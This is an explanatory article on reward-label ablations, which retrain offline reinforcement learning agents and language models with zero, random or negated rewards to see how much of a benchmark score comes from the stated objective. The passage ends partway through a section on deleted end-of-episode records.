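# Whether benchmark scores reflect a stated objective or biases in training data

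## What a benchmark score can come from

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used recordings of earlier attempts to train a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. They first set every reward in the recordings (the number that marks a step as good or bad) to zero. On some sets of recordings, this robot scored higher than one trained with the same algorithm on the true rewards.

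A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, which researchers use to compare trained systems. They usually attribute a high score to the training objective, but it may also depend on who collected the data and what they left out, abilities the model had before this training, tendencies of the training algorithm, or how the test was run. A reward-label ablation is an experiment that separates the objective's share of the score from the rest. The experimenter trains the system again with the rewards replaced by zeros, noise or their own negatives, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much of the score remains. Zeros carry no information about the task, so whatever score remains with them must come from something other than the rewards. Researchers have run this experiment on agents that learn from recorded behaviour and on language models that learn from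 automatically marked answers.

### Learning from recordings

Reinforcement learning trains a policy: the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent picks its next action. The training procedure assigns a reward to each action and adjusts the policy to make the rewards larger. For the one-legged robot, which researchers call the hopper, the true reward at each step is

reward = 1 (while the robot is upright) + forward speed − 0.001 × (torque)²

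so the robot earns a bonus for staying up, more for moving fast, and pays a small charge for effort. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. A hopper episode ends early if the body drops too low or tilts too far, or if a joint moves too fast. The rewards of an episode add up to its return (in the theory, later rewards count slightly less), and the stated objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The benchmark score is this same return on a different scale. Examiners compute it from the true reward for every policy, including one that saw nothing but zeros in training.

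Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline kind as learning from previously collected data, without collecting more during training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method is attractive where exploration would be expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. The data amounts to a table in which each row holds a situation, the action the recorded agent took, the reward, and the situation that followed. A pure reward-label ablation overwrites only the reward column.

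Behaviour cloning does not use the recorded rewards. It trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation, so its score roughly measures what copying alone can achieve. The zero-reward hopper agent also scored higher than behaviour cloning, so copying cannot be the whole explanation for its score.

### Learning from marked answers

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Some developers then add another stage. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo, a family of openly documented models, is trained after the web text on a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused material. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model has therefore been trained on a great deal of mathematics,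 and this may include the benchmark questions themselves.

Contamination means that benchmark questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recall. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that contamination can also hide the real contribution of later training, because an already inflated starting score leaves little room for improvement.

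In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes an answer and a program checks it by comparing the final result with a known solution or by running tests. A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. The language model is the policy, and each answer it produces in training is a rollout, the counterpart of an episode. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model generates its own training answers rather than learning from recorded ones, so the rewards can only act on answers it can already produce.

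An ablation in this setting replaces the checker's verdict with something else, such as a coin toss. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Spurious Rewards* with a mathematics model from the Qwen family. The model's score on a standard benchmark rose nearly as much with coin tosses as with correct marking.

### Five sources of a score

The stated objective contributes what the system learned because some actions or answers received more reward than others. People mean this part when they credit a reward function, and the ablation removes only this part.

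Data collection can contribute a good deal to a benchmark score before anyone attaches a reward. Engineers stop recording when a robot fails to reach its goal in time. In medicine or robotics, they let only qualified operators act, or they step in before an accident. Li and colleagues point out that practices like these bias a dataset, so that staying close to the data is enough for sensible behaviour. They caution that the bias can also run against the user's intentions, in which case even the right reward would not lead to the right behaviour.

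The starting model matters most for language models, and its score before further training is a poor guide to how much it matters. Mao and colleagues took two OLMo checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. Neither the objective nor the starting score can explain that difference. Sometimes the starting model contributes a habit more than knowledge. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* interprets much of RLVR's effect on these Qwen models as making them reason in computer code more often, which they already did frequently.

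Training algorithms can themselves bias a model's behaviour. Offline algorithms are pessimistic by design, meaning that they assign low value to actions the data does not cover. This pushes the policy towards actions in the data, whatever the rewards are. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far a single update can move the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours behaviour that was already likely. Other researchers think the effect is too small to matter, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable reward checks, treats the question as open.

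A score can also come from the way a model is evaluated. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanies the work on Qwen, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved a Qwen model's result on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. Evaluation also includes choosing which trained system to report. For most of their algorithms, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings on each dataset and kept the one whose policies scored best on the real task. They then retrained with new random seeds, which guards against a lucky run. However, because they chose the settings using real-task scores, the true objective still had a little influence on the results, even where every reward was zero.

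### The question an ablation asks

The ablation puts a counterfactual question: what would this system have scored if its rewards had not expressed the task, and nothing else had been different? Write J(r) for the score, always marked by the true standard, of a system trained on rewards r. The experiment estimates

J(true reward) − J(wrong reward)

where a wrong reward is any replacement that fails to express the task: zero, random, negated, or paid for incorrect answers. A large gap means that the score depended on the labels. If the gap is close to nothing, the other four sources were enough to produce the score between them, and the subtraction cannot divide the credit among those four.

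Drug trials use a placebo arm for much the same purpose. According to *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, a control group separates outcomes caused by the treatment from those with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease or the patients' expectations. The two groups should be alike in everything that could influence the outcome except the treatment. Researchers approximate this by assigning patients at random. Machine learning experiments can match the groups more closely by using identical copies of a model. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) started two copies of a language model from identical weights and gave both the same rewards, which were determined only by the first copy's answers. The copies therefore differed only in whether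 their rewards depended on their own behaviour.

Unlike a placebo tablet, which is pharmacologically inert, a wrong reward may still change the model. Even random rewards update the weights, and those updates need not cancel out. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo checkpoint on coin-toss rewards after replacing the text of every question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run by its accuracy reintroduces some of the information that the coin tosses had excluded. Even so, the two conditions behaved quite differently although their rewards were equally uninformative.

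*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found a related problem with an extra training task instead of a reward. Language-model agents doing simulated household chores also had to learn to predict what they would observe next. Wang replaced the correct predictions with shuffled or random text. With one random seed, these "placebos" averaged 78.8% success, compared with 68.6% for the correct predictions and 48.6% for a control with matching computation but no prediction target. The exact margins deserve little weight because the preprint has a single author and this comparison covers two seeds, but the placebos clearly affected the score, since they outperformed the correct predictions.

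How much a replacement reward affects training depends on the algorithm. In RLVR, giving every answer a reward of zero leaves the model unchanged, because identical rewards make every gradient zero. Shao and colleagues tested this and saw no change. An offline algorithm can still learn when every reward is zero, because its pessimism distinguishes actions covered by its dataset from those that are not. A score from training on wrong rewards therefore needs to be compared with the score before training or the score of a cloned policy.

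Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, offline reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data is biased strongly enough toward good behavior. When both hold, removing the reward changes the score little. A small change therefore shows that the system did not need its reward labels on that dataset, but not that the algorithm is unable to use them. Testing that requires a dataset whose bias is not enough to produce a good policy without the correct reward.

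### Where the answer makes a difference

If a new offline algorithm beats its rivals on a benchmark but scores nearly as well when trained with every reward set to zero, its advantage may come from how it exploits the recorded data rather than from being better at maximising return. Drug trials can have a similar problem. According to FDA guidance, a trial that finds a new drug no worse than an established one is evidence of efficacy only if the trial could have told an effective drug from an ineffective one. Likewise, a dataset on which wrong rewards do as well as the true one can't show whether an algorithm is better at maximising return. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested for this to find tasks on which trivial rewards do not suffice. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*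 (2024) also treats a dataset as unsuitable for judging methods that learn a reward from people's preferences if wrong rewards already give high performance on it.

The source of a score also affects what will happen when the data changes. If a robot performs well because its recordings were well chosen, adding more recordings may not help. Li and colleagues found that greater variety could hurt when the rewards were poor, because a varied dataset allows many behaviors that stay within the data, and only some of them are good. A language model that recalls old benchmark problems will lose that advantage on problems written after its training data was gathered, whereas a method for solving such problems should still work.

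Mistaking the source of a score matters more when the score measures safety. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a recorded safety cost from a set of simulated driving and navigation tasks, then ran ordinary offline algorithms with no safety objective on the remaining data. These performed comparably to the best specialised safe-learning algorithms, though costs stayed high on some tasks. Filtering is a legitimate way to obtain cautious behaviour, and in some settings an easy one. But an evaluator who attributed the low costs to the reward would be wrong about what made the behaviour cautious, and might approve a retraining run that kept the reward and dropped the filter. An evaluator could also wrongly expect a better reward to correct a fault in the data. Li and colleagues warn that if recordings carry a social prejudice, relabelling them with a better reward will not easily remove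 it.

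## Choosing the replacement rewards and the comparisons

To remove the objective from a training run, an experimenter has to replace the rewards with other numbers, and no choice of numbers removes every influence that rewards can have. Zeros, coin tosses and reversed rewards remove different amounts of information about the task. An algorithm may also respond to properties of the numbers, such as their average, that the experimenter did not think of as information. A convincing ablation therefore needs more than one replacement and several reference scores, and it has to keep the true objective out of every other decision.

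### What each replacement removes and what it leaves

Setting every reward to zero removes every difference between good and bad actions. Any other constant has the same effect only if every episode has the same length, as with the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose episodes never stop early. If episodes can end early, a constant of 1 per step makes longer episodes more valuable. The hopper's true reward includes this same bonus for every step upright, so an experimenter who replaces its rewards with ones keeps part of the objective. A constant of −1 makes ending the episode early more valuable.

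Random rewards can be fixed in the dataset or drawn anew each time an answer is scored. Li and colleagues used the first kind for their robot data, giving every recorded step a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. These rewards average 0.5, so they amount to a constant bonus of 0.5 plus noise, and the bonus again favours long episodes. Drawing from −0.5 to 0.5 would keep the noise and remove the bonus. Because the numbers are fixed, a step that draws a high reward keeps it throughout training, and a flexible network can learn to prefer that step. In RLVR, the experimenter tosses a new coin for each answer, so the same answer may earn 1 on one occasion and 0 on the next. Mao and colleagues prove that such tosses carry no information about which answers are correct.

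A negated reward contains all the task information with the sign reversed, so it is not an uninformative control. For the hopper, it penalises standing and forward speed, and an algorithm that maximised it perfectly would produce about the worst hopper possible. Negation is therefore a stress test: if the score stays high, something in the data or the algorithm was strong enough to override the reward labels, and if it collapses, the algorithm was following them.

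Testing both zero and negated rewards can prevent a wrong conclusion about whether an algorithm uses its reward labels. Li and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline reinforcement learning algorithm, on half-cheetah recordings of mixed quality from the standard D4RL datasets. D4RL scores are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert reference policy gets 100. CQL scored 75.2 with the true rewards and 81.2 with zeros, which on its own would suggest that it made no use of the labels. But it scored only 42.4 with negated rewards, so it was clearly sensitive to the labels.

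When answers are either right or wrong, the experimenter can reverse the check and give 1 to every incorrect answer. Mao and colleagues point out that this still uses correctness information, since the program has to consult the true answer each time. Shao and colleagues instead labelled each training question by majority vote among the starting model's own answers, kept only the questions where the vote was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched the wrong label. Correct answers and all other wrong answers earned 0. This reward favours one plausible error per question, and the model still has to reason through to a final answer that a program can read.

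Format rewards ignore correctness and depend only on whether the model follows instructions about how to present its answer. Shao and colleagues rewarded any response containing a non-empty answer box, the notation specified in the Qwen mathematics model's instructions. If the benchmark's marking program accepts only boxed answers, using the box is part of what the score measures. Mao and colleagues deal with this by marking responses to their arithmetic problems twice. A lenient marker searches the response for an answer and, if all else fails, takes the last number in it, while a strict marker accepts only a number on the requested final line. If a format reward raises the strict score but leaves the lenient score unchanged, the model has learned how to present its answers.

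### The same label in different algorithms

GRPO does not use rewards directly. It converts them into advantages, which determine whether an answer becomes more or less likely. For a group of answers to the same question, the advantage of answer i is

advantage(i) = (reward(i) − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and all advantages are zero if the rewards are equal. Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1. The algorithm then applies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer.

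If every answer receives the same reward, whatever its value, the numerator in the formula is zero for all of them and the reward contributes no gradient. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the advantages, so the bonus of 0.5 in a uniform random reward has no effect here. Negating the rewards reverses the sign of every advantage. Giving 1 to incorrect answers and 0 to correct ones does the same, so in GRPO these two replacements are the same experiment. Rewarding one chosen wrong answer per question is different, because it discourages other mistakes as well as the correct answer.

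The formula shows why the odds of a coin-toss reward affect the speed of training. In a group of eight answers, fair coins give all eight the same reward only once in 128 groups, so almost every question produces an update. If each answer has a 0.001 chance of a reward, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a rewarded answer, and the rest produce no update. When only one of the eight answers receives a reward, its advantage is about 2.6 and each other answer's is about −0.4. Shao and colleagues tried probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 as well as their usual 0.5, and found similar improvements, reached at different speeds.

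Pessimism lets an offline algorithm learn from rewards that are all zero. Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world with PEVI, a planning algorithm that subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the action occurs in the recordings, so even when all rewards are zero, the penalty for an action recorded once is ten times as large as for one recorded a hundred times.

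Discounting makes it possible to work out how strongly each replacement favours staying upright. With a discount of 0.99, the value Li and colleagues used for the hopper, each reward counts for 1% less than the one before. A steady reward of r per step is then worth

r × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = r / (1 − 0.99) = 100r

to an agent that never falls. To an agent that falls after 100 steps it is worth 100r × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 63r, if the algorithm treats the fall as the end of all reward. A random reward averages 0.5 per step, so it is worth about 50 to the first agent and 32 to the second.

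That calculation leaves out pessimism. Two of the algorithms that Li and colleagues tested, ATAC and PSPI, set a floor on the values they use as learning targets. The floor is twice the discounted sum of the worst reward over an endless episode, where a worst reward above −1 is counted as −1. For the rewards below, the floor is −200. If the recordings contain nothing after a fall and the algorithm assigns the floor to this unknown future, −200 discounted over 100 steps becomes about −73. This is the extreme case, since the algorithm may assign a higher value.

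| Reward per upright step | Never falls | Falls at step 100, reward ends there | Falls at step 100, future valued at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −73 |
| Random, 0 to 1 (average 0.5) | 50 | 32 | −42 |
| Constant 1 | 100 | 63 | −10 |
| Negated upright bonus, −1 | −100 | −63 | −137 |

If reward stops at the fall, the two agents score equally under zero rewards, the one that stays up scores higher under random rewards, and the one that falls scores higher under negated rewards. With full pessimism, the agent that stays up scores higher in all four rows, including the negated one. Whether a negated reward teaches the hopper to fall or to stand thus depends on the value the algorithm assigns to anything missing from its data. It also depends on whether the data include falls as legitimate endings, which is why Li and colleagues deleted those records from the wrong-reward data.

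Whether random rewards favour good or bad behaviour can also depend on the task. Meta-World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, in which a good policy finishes quickly. Li and colleagues rescaled its true rewards to lie between −1 and 0, so that each step before success is penalised. Random and negated rewards are then never negative, so taking longer increases the total reward. With their discount of 0.998 for these tasks, random rewards add up to about 158 over a failed recording of 500 steps and about 45 over one that succeeds at step 100. Random rewards that favour good behaviour in the hopper therefore favour failure here, unless pessimism about what comes after the 500th step outweighs them.

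Even two pessimistic algorithms can perform differently when trained with the same zero rewards. On varied hopper recordings (D4RL's medium-replay dataset), ATAC scored 65.7 with zero rewards and PSPI scored 32.4, although both scored above 101 with the true rewards. Li and colleagues also tested the Decision Transformer, which has no pessimism setting. It predicts the next action from recent history and a requested total reward. When every reward is zero, all recordings have the same total, so the requested total provides no information and the model can only copy actions, using up to 20 steps of context. When the rewards are negated, the experimenters request a total typical of the tenth of recordings with the highest negated reward, which are the worst recordings by the true reward.

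### The comparisons

For a language model, the first reference score is the base model's score before any reinforcement learning. The base model has to be tested with a suitable prompt, because changing the prompt can raise a Qwen model's score almost as much as training it with rewards assigned by coin toss. A GRPO run with every reward set to zero is a further check. Its final score should match the base model's, and if it does not, something other than the reward is changing the score.

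An untrained robot controller is a poor reference because it can hardly do anything. A better reference for offline agents is the behaviour policy, which is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the recordings. Li and colleagues calculate its score directly from the dataset. A wrong-reward agent that beats this score has done more than match the average quality of its data. This comparison is only possible if the test resembles the recordings, and Li and colleagues omit it for Meta-World, where the trained agents face goals that do not occur in the data.

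The next reference is behaviour cloning, which can score higher or lower than the behaviour policy because a network that averages over many recorded actions may smooth out mistakes or blend incompatible choices. The last reference is a run on the true rewards with the same algorithm, data and amount of training. If the experimenter deleted records for the wrong-reward runs, one true-reward run should also use the shortened data.

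ATAC's results on the varied hopper recordings show why all of these are necessary.

| Policy | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 15.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.7 |
| ATAC, negated rewards | 48.1 |
| ATAC, zero rewards | 65.7 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 77.2 |
| ATAC, true rewards, same records deleted | 99.4 |
| ATAC, true rewards, full data | 101.5 |

The zero-reward agent scored more than twice as high as behaviour cloning but a third lower than the agent trained on the true reward. With only one of these comparisons, it would look like either a striking success or a failure. Much of the score did not need the labels, but they still added about 34 points on matched data. The agent trained on random rewards scored higher than the zero-reward agent at the same pessimism setting. The random rewards' built-in bonus for long episodes does not explain the gap, since both agents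 stayed upright for a little over 900 steps on average.

If training on the true reward and training on wrong rewards produce similar scores, more reference policies will not help, and the experimenter needs another dataset. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes new datasets recorded for this purpose in Meta-World and another robot simulator.

### How the objective leaks back in

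Overwriting the reward column still leaves information about the task in a dataset, most directly in the end-of-episode flags. The hopper's designers chose the height, tilt and joint speed at which an episode stops, and those thresholds define failure. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues added a flag that ends the episode when the robot reaches its goal. They say that the original recordings, which all run for 500 steps whether they succeed or fail, generally lack the bias that lets an agent learn from wrong rewards. The added flag therefore gave their zero-reward agents a signal of which recordings had succeeded, as would happen in a workplace where people stop recording once the job is done.

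Filtering the training data can do the same. In their safety experiment, Li and colleagues used the safety labels to choose the data rather than to set the reward. Shao and colleagues say their replacement rewards don't need the true answers, but the version that rewards incorrect answers needs them to find the questions on which the majority vote was wrong. Those questions are also likely to be harder than average for the model, so this run differs from the true-reward run in its questions as well as its labels. Training on the same questions with the true answers would separate the two effects.

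Selection after training is easier to overlook. A researcher who saves a model every few steps and reports the best checkpoint has used the true score to decide when to stop. Li and colleagues avoid this on D4RL by evaluating the final policy of each run. Choosing the best random seed also uses the true score. Mao and colleagues show that picking one of N finished runs conveys at most log₂N bits about the true answers, or three bits for eight runs. They add that even one bit can make a large difference to the score, since it is enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one. In their data, eight coin-toss runs from an OLMo checkpoint that started at 13.5% on arithmetic gained 26.8 points on average. The best run gained 64 points, finishing at 77.5%, so more than half of its gain comes from choosing the run after seeing the scores.

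Hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter fixes before training, need the most care in offline work. Li and colleagues used the true score to choose the settings that control the degree of pessimism, and they chose them separately for each dataset and each type of reward. On hopper recordings made by a random policy, they set ATAC's coefficient to 100 for true rewards and for zeros, 10 for random rewards and 1 for negated rewards. The runs they compared therefore differed in the algorithm's settings as well as in the reward labels.

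Retraining with ten new seeds lowered the score substantially in at least one case. On a mixed hopper dataset, PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 over the two tuning seeds but 58.8 over the ten new ones. Retraining still used the setting chosen during tuning, so it did not remove the effect of that choice.

So the claim that these agents used no reward is true of the training updates but not of the experiment as a whole. The results show that at least one of four settings gives a good policy despite wrong labels, but not that someone without the true reward could have found that setting. This matters because Li and colleagues propose offline learning for domains where good rewards are hard to obtain. The problem is smaller for judging a benchmark, because the true-reward runs were tuned the same way and the comparison is between the best results with and without true rewards. Behaviour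 cloning has no pessimism setting to tune, so some of the margin over it may come from picking the best of the four settings.

The Decision Transformer provides a partial check on the effect of tuning, because Li and colleagues did not tune it. On hopper recordings of medium quality, it scored 62.4 with the true rewards and between 62.6 and 63.5 with the three wrong ones, compared with 53.3 for behaviour cloning. Tuning cannot explain why its scores are so close. But the Decision Transformer does not explicitly maximise reward, so this result is weak evidence about how the pessimistic algorithms respond to wrong rewards.

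An experimenter can avoid most of the difficulty by choosing the settings once, on the true reward or a separate dataset, and keeping them for every replacement. However, this may lower the score of a replacement that needs a different degree of pessimism. Publishing the scores at all four settings would be more informative. If zero rewards do well at all four, the selection hardly mattered, but if they do well at only one, the result depended on having the true reward to find that setting.

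## Running the test on recorded data

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown searched D4RL for tasks that require more than trivial rewards. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained four offline algorithms on the altered data. On many tasks, the algorithms did about as well with the altered rewards as with the true ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), used the same test.

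Li and colleagues later described this as a test of zero and random rewards. The results have a column labelled "random", but it seems to hold the score of a policy that acts at random, because each robot's score is the same across all four algorithms and all of that robot's datasets.

### Which D4RL tasks need a reward

The main screen used advantage-weighted regression (AWR). The scores below are unnormalised total returns, so they can only be compared within a row. Each is an average over three random seeds.

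| Recordings | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, medium size | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Traffic merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 4138.2 | 3934.7 | 3830.2 | −285.8 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |

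In the maze, a ball has to reach a fixed target, but the recordings show it travelling between randomly chosen places. An agent that stays close to the recorded behavior therefore doesn't head for any particular place, and without the true reward the agent did worse than random actions. On the hopper and half-cheetah recordings, the true reward made little difference.

Shin, Dragan and Brown turned this into a selection rule. For each task they computed

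degradation = (true-reward score − best trivial score) / (true-reward score − worst trivial score)

where the trivial scores are those from constant rewards, zero rewards and the random policy. They set negative values to zero and used 20% as the threshold. Of 17 tasks they kept five: two mazes, traffic merging, the half-cheetah recordings made by a random policy, and a kitchen task for a robot arm. The mazes pass easily, at 86% and 87%, but the half-cheetah task only just reaches 20.0%.

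The good results with zero rewards have a simple explanation in AWR's case. AWR copies recorded actions and gives each one a weight of

exp((return that followed − expected return) / β)

where β is a fixed setting. If every reward is zero, both returns are zero and every action gets a weight of 1, so AWR becomes behaviour cloning. The zero column is therefore the score of plain copying, and on the medium hopper recordings the true reward improved on it by about a fifth. A positive constant instead gives more weight to actions from long episodes, and AWR scored higher with it than with zeros on all five hopper datasets. On hopper recordings made by a random policy, it scored 129.8 with the constant and 29.1 with zeros.

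They also conclude that training on recordings made only by experts needs no reward. AWR's results are poor evidence for this because it did badly even with the true reward, and a wrong reward can match a bad score without achieving anything. On the expert half-cheetah recordings, AWR scored 467.8 with the true reward, whereas BEAR, another of the four algorithms, scored 11,329.1. BEAR's results support the conclusion better, since it still scored 11,268.9 with the constant reward and 10,627.6 with zero reward.

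Whether a task needs a reward also depends on the algorithm. On the medium-replay half-cheetah recordings, AWR lost less than a tenth of its return when the rewards were replaced with zeros, but CQL fell from 5602.9 to −512.2. Some of CQL's results are too erratic to interpret. Constant and zero rewards set the same objective for the half-cheetah, yet on the expert recordings CQL scored 45.5 with one and 3546.6 with the other. This gap must come from unstable training or from CQL's sensitivity to the size of the reward values.

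Tasks that fail the screen are nearly useless for comparing learned rewards. Shin, Dragan and Brown tested five ways of choosing which pairs of recorded segments to ask about, and scaled the results so that the true reward gives 100 and a random policy gives 0. On the medium half-cheetah recordings, the five methods scored between 94 and 103. Training with all rewards set to zero would score about 95, so a method that had learned nothing would fall within that range. In the medium maze, the methods scored between 44 and 86, and training with zero rewards would score below 0.

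They also built new tasks whose solutions do not follow from the recordings. One uses 1,000 recordings of a randomly moved cart with a hinged pole. They trained one agent on these recordings to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it anticlockwise. An agent trained on zero rewards would be the same in both cases, so doing well at both tasks requires an informative reward. With rewards learned from preferences, the pole spun the right way for 128 of 200 steps in the clockwise task and 190 in the anticlockwise task, compared with about 72 steps in each direction in the recordings.

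### Five algorithms on thirty datasets

Li and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, and learned of the earlier work only after submitting their paper. They tested five algorithms with zero, random and negated rewards on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World datasets. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) are popular with practitioners, and the fifth is the Decision Transformer. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, including some 6,600 used only to choose settings. Each reported score is an average over ten new random seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

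The D4RL datasets cover the hopper, the half-cheetah and walker2d, a two-legged walker that can also fall. Each robot has recordings from a random policy, a partly trained policy ("medium"), the policies that preceded the medium one in training ("medium-replay"), an expert, and a mixture of the medium and expert policies. The table shows ATAC's normalised scores.

| Recordings | Behaviour cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
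|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d, random | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
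| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
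| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Training with zeros instead of the true rewards clearly lowered the score on seven datasets, raised it on three and left it about the same on five. Three of those five are the expert datasets, where copying the recorded actions is enough to score well. Equal scores mean little when both are close to a random policy's, as on the random half-cheetah recordings, where ATAC scored 2.2 whatever the rewards were because it learned almost nothing with any of them. CQL scored 30.7 on the same recordings with the true rewards and 1.0 with zeros, so the recordings did contain information that an algorithm could use when given the right rewards.

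The most surprising result came from the medium hopper recordings, where all three wrong rewards beat the true one by more than the variation between seeds would explain. Episode lengths help explain why. With the true reward, ATAC's hopper stayed up for an average of 808 steps out of a possible 1,000, and with zeros it stayed up for almost all of them. With zeros it earned about a tenth less per step, but more in total because it hardly ever fell.

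On the random hopper recordings, an agent can outscore the one trained on the true rewards without hopping well. The agent trained on negated rewards stayed up for 959 steps, while the one trained on the true rewards stayed up for 79. But it scored only 0.03 points per step, compared with 0.09 for the agent trained on zero rewards on the medium recordings. The negated-reward agent had probably learned to stand rather than hop, and the benchmark gave it a bonus for staying upright.

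The true reward matters more on the half-cheetah, where episode length does not separate good behaviour from bad. On the medium recordings, ATAC gained about 8 points from the true reward, and with the wrong rewards it did no better than copying. On the medium-expert recordings, it gained about 45 points. Those recordings average 64.4, halfway between the medium policy's 40.7 and the expert's 88.1. Without the true reward, nothing steers an agent towards the expert half, and negated rewards steer it towards the medium half. ATAC scored 41.0 with negated rewards, almost exactly the medium policy's score. Negating the rewards also lowered PSPI's score from 86.7 to 42.2 and IQL's from 94.8 to 37.9, but the Decision Transformer's only fell from 78.8 to 78.3.

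The medium-replay recordings of the hopper and walker2d fall between these cases. With every wrong reward, ATAC did far better than copying but far worse than it did with the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of policies in the recordings.

### Success rates in Meta-World

For each Meta-World task, Li and colleagues made 110 recordings with a hand-written controller, adding random noise to its actions in 100 of them. They measured how often the trained agents succeeded with 50 goals that were not in the recordings. Behaviour cloning averaged 71% over the 15 tasks. Averaging their results over the same tasks gives the following success rates.

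| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| Decision Transformer | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Using the true reward instead of all zeros raised scores by at most a few points for any algorithm, and only IQL did much worse when the reward was negated. Even with the true reward, no algorithm did much better than copying on average, so a reward-label ablation had little gain to remove.

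The averages hide large differences between tasks. On hand-insert, ATAC succeeded 80% of the time with the true reward and 36% with zeros, but on box-close it succeeded 20% of the time with the true reward and 50% with zeros. Li and colleagues suspect that ATAC and PSPI do badly on some tasks even with the true reward because of overfitting or the difficulty of optimising over long episodes. On peg-insert-side, ATAC reached 82% with the true reward, 88% with zeros and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for copying. So the pessimistic algorithms can sometimes improve on copying without help from the reward labels.

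Because these rates depend on the end-of-episode flag that Li and colleagues added, they may not hold for Meta-World recordings in general.

### The deleted end-of-episode records

For the hopper and walker2d, the wrong-reward runs also differed from the main true-reward runs in that Li and colleagues deleted the record of each fall from the wrong-reward data. They did this partly so that falling would not count as a legitimate way to stay within the data. D4RL also puts a meaningless placeholder where the situation after a fall should be, so they could not remove the flag and keep the rest of the record.

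To separate the two changes, they trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL on the true rewards with the same records deleted, again choosing settings for each dataset. In the table, the deletion effect is the change from deleting only the fall records, and the label effect is the further change from replacing the true rewards with zeros.

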